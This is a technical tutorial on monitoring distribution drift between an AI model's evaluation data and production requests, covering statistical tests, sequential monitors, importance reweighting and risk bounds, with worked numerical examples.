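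The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test* compares two samples of an ordered quantity, such as the number of words in a request. For every possible length, it computes the share of each sample at or below that length, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. Suppose 60% of evaluation items but only 45% of production requests have at most 20 words, and the gap is smaller at every other length. The statistic is then 0.15, and with 200 records in each sample the p-value is about 2%. The test needs no bins, but it is weak at detecting changes at the extremes. If requests of more than 5,000 words rose from 1% to 4% of traffic, the gap there would be only 0.03, even though those may be the requests the assistant fails on.

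### The population stability index

Banks often use the *population stability index*, or PSI, to check whether the people applying for loans still resemble those on whom a credit model was built. With p for the reference shares and q for the current ones,

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q/p)

For the office assistant, short questions contribute −0.10 × ln 0.8 = 0.022 and spreadsheet work contributes 0.10 × ln 1.5 = 0.041, so the PSI is 0.063. By convention, a value below 0.1 means the population is stable, a value between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for investigation, and a higher value may mean the model needs rebuilding. The office assistant's traffic would therefore count as stable by this standard.

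*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and cut-offs of the population stability index to Lewis, who used them in 1994 in an example about credit scores without stating a statistical hypothesis. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) points out that people use the cut-offs without reference to rates of false alarms or missed changes. The cut-offs also vary between sources. *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, puts the upper one at 0.2.

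Without drift, the PSI of two samples with n and m records and C categories averages roughly (C − 1)(1/n + 1/m). For three categories and 200 records in each sample, this is 0.02. For the 25 intent values in Microsoft's ProxyDrift, with the same sample sizes, it is 0.24, so two samples of unchanged traffic would often cross the upper cut-off. The threshold therefore has to fall as the samples grow and rise with the number of categories, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) also notes.

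Potgieter and colleagues measured the problem by simulation. With 50 records, ten equally common categories and no shift, the PSI reached 0.25 in 24% of runs. With 500 records and a real shift that had a true PSI of 0.1, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of runs. They count both results against the index, but the second seems less damaging. A large sample gives an accurate estimate of the PSI, so the estimate should rarely reach 0.25 when the true value is 0.1. If anything is wrong there, it is the choice of 0.25 as the limit.

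Missing categories are a more serious problem for evaluation sets. If a type of request makes up 5% of production and none of the evaluation set, the PSI formula divides by zero. Engineers often replace the zero with a small number. Using 0.1% gives a PSI of about 0.19, and using 0.01% gives about 0.31, so the choice determines whether the team should investigate or act. The Jensen–Shannon distance doesn't have this problem.

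### Drift that is detectable and drift that matters

A test can find no evidence or overwhelming evidence of the same drift, depending on the sample size. The table below uses the office assistant's shares and a PSI of 0.063 throughout.

| Records per side | Chi-squared | p-value | 95% interval for the rise in spreadsheet work | PSI that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.6 | 0.46 | −7 to 27 points | 0.24 |
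| 200 | 6.2 | 0.045 | 2 to 18 points | 0.060 |
| 1,000 | 31.1 | 0.0000002 | 6 to 14 points | 0.012 |

With 50 records in each sample, the test finds no evidence of drift, but the interval shows that spreadsheet work could have risen by 27 points, so the result doesn't establish that the evaluation set still matches production traffic. With 1,000 records in each, the test clearly detects drift of the same size. A p-value depends on both the size of a difference and the amount of data, so it can't show whether the difference matters. The PSI measures size, but its usual cut-offs aren't based on the task. In this example, a "stable" PSI of 0.063 accompanies a three-point fall in the success rate, which may matter a great deal to the company.

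Large samples also make trivial drift detectable. If spreadsheet work rose from 20% to 20.5% of requests and short questions fell by the same 0.5 points, the success rate would drop by 0.15 points. With 100,000 records in each sample, the chi-squared test would give a p-value of about 1%.

### Testing for a match within a tolerance

The distribution of live traffic is almost certainly not identical to that of the evaluation data, so a test of exact equality is the wrong test for drift. Seegmiller and Preum found shifts in user prompts over time, between groups of users and between places. A test of exact equality will detect such shifts sooner or later, and when it raises an alarm will depend mostly on how many records the company collects.

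Testing whether the difference exceeds a tolerance set in advance is more useful. Suppose the company accepts a change of up to 5 points in the share of spreadsheet work. It can raise an alarm if the whole confidence interval lies beyond 5 points, report a match if the whole interval lies within 5 points either way, and otherwise call the result inconclusive. In the table, 1,000 records per side are enough to raise an alarm, but the result with 200 is inconclusive.

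Showing that a shift is below a set limit takes more data than detecting a shift. Starting from a share of 20%, it takes about 1,100 records per side to distinguish a 5-point rise from no change, with 80% power and a 5% significance threshold. Showing that a harmless 3-point rise is less than 5 points takes about 5,200 per side, because the test must detect a 2-point gap instead of a 5-point one.

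The required sample size grows further when there are many categories. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) works out how it depends on the number of categories k and the distance ε that the test must detect, where ε is twice the total variation distance. *Closeness testing* compares two distributions known only from samples, and *tolerant testing* allows them to differ a little.

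| Question | Records needed, apart from constant factors |
|---|---|
| Does production equal a known set of shares, or is it at least ε away? | √k/ε² |
| Are two sampled distributions equal, or at least ε apart? | the larger of √k/ε² and k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) |
| Are they within ε/2 of each other, or at least ε apart? | about k/(ε² log k) |

Going from 100 categories to 10,000 multiplies the data needed by 10 for the test against known shares, by at most about 22 for closeness testing, and by about 50 for tolerant testing. Tolerant testing needs more data because it has to measure the distance itself, which is nearly as hard as learning the whole distribution, whereas a test of equality can add up small deviations across categories without estimating any single share well. Canonne and colleagues show that a test can allow a very small tolerance without needing more data, but the size of that tolerance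 shrinks as the number of categories grows. For practical tolerances, a few broad categories are therefore a better choice than every combination of ProxyDrift's labels.

Potgieter and colleagues adapt the chi-squared test for a reference with known shares so that it tolerates a change of up to δ in any one share. The user chooses δ. The test calculates PRS = Σ (q − p)²/p and compares n × PRS, where n is the number of current records, with the values that chance would produce in the worst case that δ allows. For 1,000 production requests to the office assistant, n × PRS is 70. With δ set to 5 percentage points, chance would push the statistic above about 40 only 5% of the time, so the drift exceeds the tolerance.

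They recommend tying δ to the sampling error, which makes the tolerance shrink as the sample grows. In their settings, the acceptable change is about 4 percentage points with 50 records in 5 categories but only 0.15 points with 10,000 records in 20 categories. A large company following this rule would again get alarms about trivial drift, which partly defeats the purpose of having a tolerance. It makes more sense to derive δ from the change in the evaluation score that the company is willing to accept.

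### How the tests compare on images and text

Rabanser and colleagues compared shift detectors on two sets of small images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). They added noise, rotated images, removed part of one class or made adversarial changes, then tested for shift at the 5% significance level using samples of 10 to 10,000 altered images. Most methods first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. The table shows how often three of the methods detected the shifts.

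| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on an image classifier's output probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD on features from an untrained neural network | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Classifier trained to tell old images from new | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The KS tests did surprisingly well, given that they examine one number at a time and use a strict correction for multiple testing. The sizes of the sample and the shift mattered more than the choice among the better methods. With 100 images, the best method detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. With 10,000 images, the figure for small shifts rose only to 54%. The detectors also found a difference between MNIST's training and test sets, although the split is supposedly random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. The p-value for the sixes was below one in a billion,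 but the difference did not harm the classifier.

These percentages depend on the mix of artificial shifts and don't apply to text. *DetAIL* (2022), which presents a drift detector for language, cites a study that tried KS and kernel tests on document embeddings and concluded that text needs its own detectors. Sodar and Sekseria (2023) ran a small comparison on news articles in *Detecting covariate drift in text data using document embeddings and dimensionality reduction*. They tested sets of 5,000 articles, containing between 0% and 100% sports, against a reference set of 15,000 articles containing none. With 10% sports, nearly every combination of embedding and test gave an average p-value of 0.01 or less.

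In Sodar and Sekseria's tests without drift, p-values should have averaged about 0.5 or higher, but with embeddings based on word frequencies, MMD gave 0.00, a false alarm on all five test sets. With Doc2Vec, a small neural embedding, the averages were 0.07 for MMD and 0.08 for KS. The likely cause is that they fitted the embeddings to the reference articles, so new articles from the same source looked different. Rabanser and colleagues avoided this by fitting their features on a separate training set and running the tests on two samples not used in the fitting. An engineer who trains an embedding or draws cluster boundaries should do the same, and should always run the detector on two samples of unchanged traffic first.

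Evaluation sets are usually much smaller than production samples, which causes problems for some tests. In *ASK-NN*, Zakharov, Oblovatny and Zaytsev (2026) designed a test for samples of unequal size. It pools the embeddings from both samples and counts the evaluation items whose nearest neighbour is another evaluation item. With 500 evaluation items and 5,000 production requests, the share should be about 9% if there is no drift. A much higher share means that the evaluation items form their own clusters. The test was competitive with kernel methods at detecting machine-written text and false statements by language models, but Zakharov and colleagues didn't try it on user traffic.

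### Many dimensions and many weeks

With a 5% threshold, each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. ProxyDrift has 21 dimensions, and if they were independent, testing each one once would have a 1 − 0.95²¹, or 66%, chance of at least one false alarm. One test run weekly for a year has a 93% chance of at least one. Testing all 21 dimensions every week would produce about 55 false alarms a year, and engineers would soon stop reading the alarms.

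The *Bonferroni correction* divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 21 dimensions, a p-value must be below 0.24% to raise an alarm, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5% however the dimensions overlap. The correction also lowers the test's power. The office assistant's test has 60% power with 200 records a side, and the company would need about 410 a side to keep that power after the correction.

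*False discovery rate* control is less strict. It limits the expected share of alarms that are false, which is often what matters to an engineer who has to investigate them. The Benjamini–Hochberg method sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 5%/21, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. It finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then raises an alarm for that one and every smaller one. If the three smallest were 0.001, 0.004 and 0.007 and the others were large, it would flag all three, while Bonferroni would flag only the first. The standard guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

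Some of ProxyDrift's 21 dimensions overlap heavily, so a Bonferroni correction is too strict. A permutation test can account for this overlap. The engineer records the largest standardised gap on any dimension for each shuffle, then compares the real gaps with the distribution of these maxima.

The 93% figure for a year of weekly tests also assumes that the tests are independent. If every week is compared with the same reference sample, an unrepresentative sample makes all the tests more likely to raise a false alarm. Such false alarms come in runs and can look like persistent drift.

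### Tests that allow constant looking

The usual tests assume that someone decides beforehand when to check the data. An engineer who adds each day's requests to the sample, recalculates the p-value and stops when it falls below 5% will eventually get an alarm even if nothing changes. Sequential tests allow continuous monitoring by framing the problem as a bet against the null hypothesis. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) traces this approach to Abraham Wald and Herbert Robbins.

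Suppose the null hypothesis is that spreadsheet work makes up 20% of requests. A bettor starts with $1. Each spreadsheet request multiplies the bettor's wealth by 1.5, and any other request multiplies it by 0.875. If the hypothesis is true, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 1.5 + 0.8 × 0.875 = 1, so the game is fair. The bettor's wealth is an *e-value*, a measure of the evidence against the hypothesis. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it *ever* reaches $20 in a fair game is at most 5%, so the engineer can check after every request and raise an alarm at $20 while keeping the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's life within that limit. If the true share is 30%, the wealth reaches $20 after roughly 106 requests.

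A bet can include a tolerance. With multipliers of 1.2 and 0.933, the game is fair when the share is 25% and unfavourable to the bettor when it is lower, so reaching $20 is evidence that the share exceeds 25%. At a true share of 30%, reaching $20 takes about 470 requests, compared with 106 without the tolerance. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) uses similar bets to monitor a deployed model's average loss instead of its inputs. The loss is closer to what the company wants to know, but measuring it requires some way to score production answers.

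Simple bets can be badly matched to the change that occurs. The first bet above would lose money if the share fell, and also if it rose only to 24%, because the stakes are too high for such a small rise. Simple bets also lose money while nothing changes. After 1,000 ordinary requests, the bettor would typically have almost nothing left and would then need about 1,000 more requests, instead of 106, to detect a rise to 30%.

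An *e-detector* deals with the losses by starting a new bettor with $1 at every request and, in one version, adding up everyone's money. If the alarm threshold is $10,000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 10,000 requests. For a monitor that will run for years, this guarantee is often more practical than a 5% limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm, because the company can choose a false alarm rate it can handle and restart the monitor after each alarm.

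*Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) also lets the bettor learn which direction to bet on. Before each new record, the system uses the stream so far to guess when the data changed and trains a classifier to separate earlier records from later ones. It then bets that the next record will look like the later group, and measures the result against a fixed calibration sample of unchanged data. The classifier must not be trained on that sample, or the game would no longer be nearly fair. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of an infinitely large calibration sample, but 30 records were enough in the paper's experiments.

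Zhou and colleagues tested one stream of restaurant reviews in which mentions of ambience rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest of the learning monitors had a language model propose yes-or-no questions about the reviews, and it soon found the right one. A fixed monitor was slow even though it had been given a text description of the correct change. A second stream contained records from a hospital where software drafts clinical notes, covering the 60 days before and after a known model update. The monitors that used embeddings were faster on this stream, probably because the update changed the notes in many ways. The language model's questions still helped to explain the change by showing that doctors less often needed to reorganise the drafts or cut unnecessary text. The researchers built both streams by drawing records from pools, so the results don't show how well the method works when accounts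 send hundreds of similar requests.

*Conformal test martingales* are another kind of bet (a martingale is a player's wealth in a fair game). They use only the rank of each new record among earlier ones, for example by length, so they need no assumption about the shape of the distribution. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, calculate the exact probabilities when the reference sample stays fixed. For example, 99 reference requests sorted by length leave 100 gaps, counting both ends. Without drift, the first new request is equally likely to fall into any of them. If it is longer than every reference request, the chance that the next one will be too is 2/101, because the first result suggests that the top gap is wide. In general, after t − 1 new records, of which N fell into a given gap, the chance that the next record falls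 there is (1 + N)/(n + t), where n is the size of the reference sample.

These odds keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below the chosen level, even with a small reference sample. In a test on badly corrupted images with 20 reference images, the method reached an 80% detection rate after 28 new images, compared with 176 for a standard conformal martingale. The engineer still has to choose what to bet on. Bets on a general rise or fall had almost no power against changes that only widened the spread, while bets on the spread detected them nearly every time. Splitting the stake between the two bets worked for both kinds of change.

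### Seasonal baselines and the choice of reference

All these guarantees assume that unchanged traffic behaves like independent draws from one distribution. Real traffic varies with weekends, school terms and tax deadlines, so a test that compares a Sunday with a Wednesday will correctly detect a difference that doesn't warrant an alarm.

Comparing whole weeks removes the weekly cycle, and comparing December with the previous December removes most of the yearly one. If the company keeps one fingerprint per week, it can also use past weeks to set the threshold. Suppose it measures the distance from the evaluation set to the current week and to each of the last 19 comparable weeks. If the weeks are interchangeable, the current one has a 1 in 20 chance of being the farthest away, so an alarm that fires only when it is the farthest has a false-alarm rate of 5%. This threshold accounts for the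 ordinary variation caused by large accounts, which a test that treats records as independent would miss. A false-alarm rate below 5% requires more past weeks.

The monitor also needs either a *frozen* reference sample, which stays the same until someone replaces it, or a *rolling* one, which moves forward so that the monitor compares each week with the previous week or month. Suppose spreadsheet work rises by one point a week, from 20% to 30%, and the company samples 1,000 requests each week. A comparison with the previous week has less than a 10% chance of detecting each step, barely more than its false-alarm rate. After ten weeks, if short questions have fallen by as much, a comparison with the first week gives the chi-squared value of 31.1 from the table above. A rolling reference is good at dating a sudden change but can miss a slow one completely, so an attacker could also shift the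 reference in small steps.

A third option is to keep every record and let the reference grow, as the original conformal martingales do. After a change, the new records enter the reference and make later ones look normal. Adding 1,000 records with 30% spreadsheet work to 1,000 with 20% raises the reference share to 25% and halves the apparent drift. In simulations, Kuang and Xia's method needed 10% to 42% fewer records than a growing reference to reach 80% detection.

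Freezing the reference also limits how reliably a test can detect drift. Kuang and Xia prove that if a test guarantees its false-alarm rate for every possible distribution, the size of the reference limits the test's power, however long the test runs. For a normally distributed quantity that shifts by a fifth of a standard deviation, a reference of 100 records allows at most a 64% chance of ever detecting the change. An unlimited stream of production data would determine the new distribution exactly but add no information about the old one. The company should therefore collect a large reference at the start.

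A short rolling window can also be too noisy to use. *Joint Detection of Fraud and Concept Drift in Online Conversations with LLM-Assisted Judgment* (2025) compared references for detecting when a conversation turns towards fraud. A fixed set of normal messages caused false alarms in 35% of the 84 conversations without drift, and a moving window within the conversation caused them in 99%. The window held only a few messages, so the result is weak evidence about comparisons between whole weeks of traffic. Even the fixed reference, though, gave far too many false alarms for routine use.

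The main comparison has a fixed reference, because the evaluation set doesn't change until someone edits it. Adding a rolling comparison of current with recent production traffic helps to date a change and link it to a product launch or a new customer. When an engineer accepts a change as permanent and replaces the reference, the old fingerprint should stay on file. Otherwise a series of small, reasonable updates would hide gradual drift, just as a rolling window does.

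## Working out whether the drift changes the evaluation result

A drift alarm shows that requests have changed, not that the system now does better or worse. If spreadsheet work had replaced requests on which the office assistant had the same success rate, even a large shift would have left the overall score unchanged. A company with a separate score for each type of request can often calculate the effect of a shift without running new tests.

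### Reweighting the evaluation records

*Importance weighting* gives each evaluation record a weight equal to its category's share of production divided by its share of the evaluation set. Suppose the office assistant's evaluation set has 1,000 records:

| Request type | Records | Successes | Weight | Weighted records | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short questions | 500 | 450 | 0.40/0.50 = 0.8 | 400 | 360 |
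| Document drafting | 300 | 240 | 0.30/0.30 = 1 | 300 | 240 |
| Spreadsheet work | 200 | 120 | 0.30/0.20 = 1.5 | 300 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 810 | | 1,000 | 780 |

When weighted by real usage, the score falls from 81% to 78%, which is the rate users get. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark publishers report scores weighted this way.

Unequal weights make a sample less informative. With w for the weight of each record, the effective sample size is

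(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (500 × 0.8² + 300 × 1² + 200 × 1.5²) = 1,000² / 1,070 ≈ 935

The loss is small here because no weight is far from 1. If the evaluation set had 680 short questions and only 20 spreadsheet tasks, each spreadsheet task would have a weight of 15, and the effective size would be about 199.

The corrected score has a margin of error of about 2.7 points. The estimate of the 3-point fall is more precise because both scores are calculated from the same answers. Its margin is 0.7 points if the company knows the production shares exactly, 1.1 if it estimated them from 1,000 independent requests, and 1.9 if it used 200. In this example, labelling more production requests by type would therefore improve the estimate of the fall more than adding evaluation records.

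Importance weighting also works without categories. In *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025), Shi, Jiang and colleagues modelled the distribution of prompt embeddings in each of two collections of programming problems and calculated the weights from these two models. They then used the scores of four CodeLlama models on one collection to predict their scores on the other. They limited extreme weights, which makes the estimate steadier but moves it back towards the uncorrected score. The average error was 1.1 points on CodeBLEU, which measures similarity to a reference solution.

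That result is less impressive than it looks. Some of the alternatives Shi and colleagues tried, such as linear regression, had errors of the same size but opposite sign when the two collections swapped roles. Using the old score unchanged would produce the same pattern, so the uncorrected scores probably differed by only about 1.7 points. When they modelled the embeddings with mixtures of bell curves instead, the error was around 30 points. An engineer with usable categories should start with those, because a ratio of two shares is easy to check.

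### Where the corrected score goes wrong

Reweighting assumes that the success rate within each category is the same in the evaluation set and in production, and that every production category appears in the evaluation set. Several common changes violate one of these assumptions.

Suppose spreadsheet users move from simple sums to financial models. The evaluation set has 200 spreadsheet tasks, of which 160 are sums and 40 are financial models. The success rate is 65% on sums and 40% on financial models, or 60% across all 200 tasks. In production, 80% of spreadsheet requests are now for financial models, so the success rate for spreadsheet work falls to 45%. The overall success rate in production is 73.5%, but the corrected score is still 78% because it uses the 60% rate for spreadsheet work.

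Splitting spreadsheet work into two categories would fix the problem in this example. The weights become 0.375 for sums and 6 for financial models, and the corrected score is 73.5%. However, the effective sample size falls to 480, and much of the corrected score depends on 40 records. Finer categories make the first assumption more plausible, but they also make the weights more extreme and leave more categories with no evaluation records.

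If 5% of production requests are legal questions and the evaluation set has none, reweighting can't account for them, because their weight would be 5% divided by zero. The company can still reweight the evaluation results to match the other 95%. If the estimated success rate for that 95% is 78%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 74.1%, if the system fails on every legal question, to 79.1%, if it succeeds on all of them.

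Weights can't correct for concept drift either, because they don't change how any record is marked. Outdated stored answers make the score too low if the assistant is up to date, as with GPT-4o-mini, and too high if it repeats the outdated answers.

A software fault can make reweighting worse than doing nothing. Suppose a bug removes the attachment from half of all spreadsheet requests, and the classifier counts those requests as short questions. The measured production shares become 55% short questions, 30% drafting and 15% spreadsheet work, so the corrected score rises to 82.5%. If the assistant fails every request that lost its attachment, the actual score in production is 69%.

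*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem on a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. In one scenario customers actually listened less, and in another a fault recorded zero activity for a random half of them. The table gives the error in the estimated F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1.

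| What changed | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of the data | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

*Optimal transport* pairs each new record with a labelled old one and keeps the old label. This suits a recording fault, where customers look different but are as likely to cancel as before. Each method worked for one cause and failed badly for the other, and both were worse than no correction when the causes occurred together. Leest and colleagues couldn't identify the cause from the shift in the data, so they use information from the data pipeline, such as a record of failed joins between tables. They then reproduce the fault on labelled data. The office assistant's engineers could similarly remove the attachments from half of the spreadsheet tasks in the evaluation set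 and rerun the evaluation.

### What LENS found about real prompts

The size of a shift is a poor guide to the harm it does, as Seegmiller and Preum show in LENS, a study of WildChat that appeared at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). They divided the English opening prompts separately by time into 12 periods, by user into 8 groups based on when people joined and how much they wrote, and by location into 9 cities or states. They then paired training prompts from one part with test prompts from another, which gave 192 settings.

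Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, on each of 27 datasets, which gave 81 models. In every setting, each of these models answered the same 100 test prompts as a model trained on the target group's own data, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better.

| Training and test prompts differ in | Average MAUVE | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
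| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Region | 0.05 | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Random samples of the prompts had an average MAUVE of 0.96. The average loss rate of 73% is the share of head-to-head comparisons lost, not a fall in accuracy. A model could narrowly lose most of these comparisons and still answer nearly every request acceptably.

Prompts from different user groups were slightly more alike, as measured by MAUVE, than prompts from different periods, but the loss rate was twice as high across user groups. A MAUVE alarm threshold that suited changes over time would therefore be far too lenient for a new group of users. MAUVE was more useful for changes over time alone, since both the drift and the losses grew with the time gap between training and test prompts.

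The study design may partly explain the difference in loss rates. In the time settings, both models were trained on the same early months, and the competitor was also trained on later ones. The user groups and regions had no such overlap in training data. Some heavy users also sent the same template repeatedly with small changes. Seegmiller and Preum kept the training and test prompts separate, but one user's prompts could still appear in both sets, which would favour the model trained on the target group.

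LENS compares training prompts with later prompts, so it doesn't measure how wrong an evaluation score becomes when the evaluation set is out of date. Its results may also not hold for much larger models trained on more varied data.

### Tests that respond only to harm

Instead of testing whether requests have changed, a company can test whether failures have increased. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, introduced a sequential test of this kind for cases where correct answers arrive immediately or after a delay. It has three parts:

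- an upper confidence limit on the failure rate in the evaluation data
- a lower confidence limit on the average failure rate in production so far, valid however often the engineer checks it
- a tolerance for how much worse production may be.

The test raises an alarm when the production limit exceeds the evaluation limit plus the tolerance. It makes no assumption about the kind of shift, so it can detect concept drift as long as the new labels are correct. It does assume that records are independent, which is false when the requests come from a few large accounts.

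The office assistant example shows how much data this takes. Its failure rate is 19% in evaluation and 22% in production, and the company tolerates a rise of 2 points. With 1,000 evaluation records, a simple and cautious formula (Hoeffding's inequality) puts the upper limit on the evaluation failure rate at 22.9%. Adding the 2 tolerated points gives an alarm threshold of 24.9%. The production failure rate of 22% would almost never trigger the alarm, however many production responses people checked. Lowering the threshold to 22% would take about 15,000 evaluation records with this formula, or over 4,000 with a tighter one.

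*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a few human labels with many machine labels, because labelling production responses by hand is expensive. Suppose a language model judges 10,000 responses and marks 18% as failures. People check another 400, chosen at random, and mark 21% as failures, while the judge marks 17% of the same 400. The judge's figure is 4 points too low, so the corrected estimate is 18 + 4 = 22%. This estimate is right on average even if the judge is bad, because the human labels measure the judge's error on the same traffic, but a better judge makes it more precise.

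Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a stream of exam-style questions to a small language model, with one human-labelled and 15 machine-labelled answers at each step. From step 200 they mixed in questions that the model got wrong. The average failure rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, and the version with human labels alone at about step 530. The gain was modest, and both alarms were slow partly because the test averages over the whole period, including the 200 good steps. With a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, the alarm came at about step 450. The experiments allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm by default, which is high for routine monitoring.

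The correction for the judge's errors has to come from current data, or at least use the rates at which the judge passes good and bad answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) points out that some corrections become biased when the true success rate changes. Suppose a judge passes 90% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. In the evaluation data, where 81% of answers are good, 95% of the answers the judge passes are good, and so are 35% of the answers it fails. In production, where 78% of answers are good, the judge passes 74.6%. Applying the 95% and 35% to production gives a success rate of 79.7%, which misses more than half of the 3-point fall. Using the judge's pass rates for good and bad answers instead gives (74.6 − 20)/(90 − 20) = 78%. This is the same calculation as for label shift, and it assumes that those pass rates haven't changed.

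In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) avoid the need for production labels by training a second model to predict the size of the first model's error on each input. They use labelled data to choose a cut-off that separates large errors from small ones, and raise an alarm if the predicted error exceeds it on too many production inputs. To control false alarms, they assume that inputs wrongly flagged as high-error do not become more common in production. The second model uses only inputs, so it can't detect pure concept drift.

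Their experiments suggest that many shifts do no harm. Of 7,273 artificial shifts in tabular data such as house prices and credit records, only 1,218 detectably raised the average error, while 2,971 raised the share of large errors. The method detected 83% of the shifts that raised the share of large errors, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, it detected only 48% of harmful shifts, with about 2% false alarms. The absence of an alarm from this kind of monitor is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

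### Estimating accuracy from the model's uncertainty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the entropy of those probabilities is high when the prediction is uncertain. *Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) summarises the entropy over each answer in a few statistics, such as its average and maximum. A small classifier trained on labelled answers uses these statistics to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Averaging these probabilities over a group of requests gives an estimated accuracy for the group.

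They tried this on nine models and ten mathematics and science benchmarks. When the classifier was trained on one easy and one hard benchmark, its average error on the other eight was between 3 and 15 points, depending on the model. Training on two benchmarks of medium difficulty raised the error to between 9 and 19 points. Errors of that size would hide the office assistant's 3-point fall, but the method could still identify a type of request on which the assistant does very badly.

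A simpler method, ATC, sets a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled answers above it equals the known accuracy on that data. It then estimates accuracy on new data as the share of answers above the same threshold. Across all choices of training benchmarks, the best version of ATC had a median error of 8 points, compared with 13 for the classifier. However, ATC needs right-or-wrong labels, and many user requests have no single right answer.

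For such requests, Memoli Buffa and Del Corro trained on a language-model judge's scores on real user prompts in 11 categories. They left out one category at a time and predicted its score from the others. For four of the nine models, the correlations between the predictions and the judge's scores were between 0.79 and 0.91. For the other five, the data were consistent with no relation. Success on the benchmarks did not reliably carry over to these prompts, so a company would have to test the method on its own model and traffic first.

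Estimating quality from a model's confidence assumes that the relation between the two stays the same. Concept drift can break this assumption, because a model can remain just as confident in an answer that was right last year but is wrong now. A new temperature setting or answer format can also change the entropy of the model's outputs without changing their quality.

### Risk bounds when prompts change

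Sometimes a company needs a guarantee more than a best estimate, for example that the typical response stays below some level of toxicity. A *risk bound* is an upper limit that holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) extend such bounds to covariate shift. They train a classifier to tell old requests from new ones and use it to estimate importance weights. They then keep each old, scored record with a probability that depends on its weight, so the remaining records resemble the new requests. They also loosen the bound to allow for errors in the weights.

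Zollo and colleagues had 40,000 scored responses to ordinary chat requests and 38,961 unscored requests from people trying to provoke harmful answers. The ordinary requests gave an upper bound of 0.00078 on the median toxicity score, but the actual median on the hostile requests was 0.00083. The corrected bound of 0.01541 held but was almost 19 times the actual value. It could show that median toxicity was low, but not whether it had doubled. The corrected bound is guaranteed only if each request carries the same risk as before and the unscored sample represents future traffic.

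*PromptShift-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) studies a different kind of guarantee, which makes no assumption about how prompts change. Before each response, the system sets an upper limit on the response's risk score, and a high limit can trigger human review. If the target is for 10% of responses to exceed their limits, the system becomes more cautious after each one that does and slightly less cautious after each one that doesn't. With a step size of 0.01 for these adjustments, the share of responses that exceed their limits must be within 0.9 percentage points of the target after 10,000 responses.

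This requires a risk score for every response soon after the decision, which most companies don't have. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average, so several good weeks can offset a very bad one. Opoku and Banahene tried giving more weight to past prompts that resembled the current one, but found no consistent advantage over using recent prompts.

### Choosing a response to an alarm

The company should first decide how large an error in the reported score it can accept, say 2 points. It can then respond to an alarm in this order:

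1. **Check for a fault.** A change in the logging, the handling of attachments or the category classifier can look like a change in users. The engineers should repair it and measure the drift again before they reweight anything.
2. **Look for missing categories.** If m% of production requests belong to categories with no evaluation records, a score of 78% for the rest could be too high by up to 0.78m points. With a 2-point tolerance, a missing share above about 2.6% calls for new evaluation items.
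3. **Reweight the records.** If the score moves by less than 2 points and the success rates within categories still look credible, the company can note the alarm and take no further action. In the running example it moves by 3, so the company should report 78%. If the effective sample size is too small for a useful answer, it needs more items of the underrepresented types.
4. **Get fresh labels if success within a category may have changed.** One warning sign is a classifier that can still separate production requests from evaluation items of the same category. People should then score a random sample of current responses. Detecting a fall from 60% to 45% in spreadsheet work takes about 150 labelled requests, given the 200 already in the evaluation set and the usual 80% power. If the rates agree closely enough for the chosen tolerance, the reweighted score can stand. If they don't, the company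 should use the fresh labels for its current estimate and replace the outdated part of the evaluation set.

Human reviewers should also regularly check a small random sample of production responses, because alarms based on inputs may never detect concept drift.

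## Rebuilding the evaluation set from production traffic

Reweighting can only use the items a company already has. If users send requests that no item covers, or if the items in a category have gone stale, the company has to change the evaluation set. It has four main options, which it can combine.

| Method | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay real conversations with a new model | Keeps the typos, earlier turns and unstated context of real use | Needs permission to use the conversations, and a grader for replies that have no stored answer |
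| Add items to thin categories | Cheap, and keeps the old items for comparison | The old items may no longer resemble current requests |
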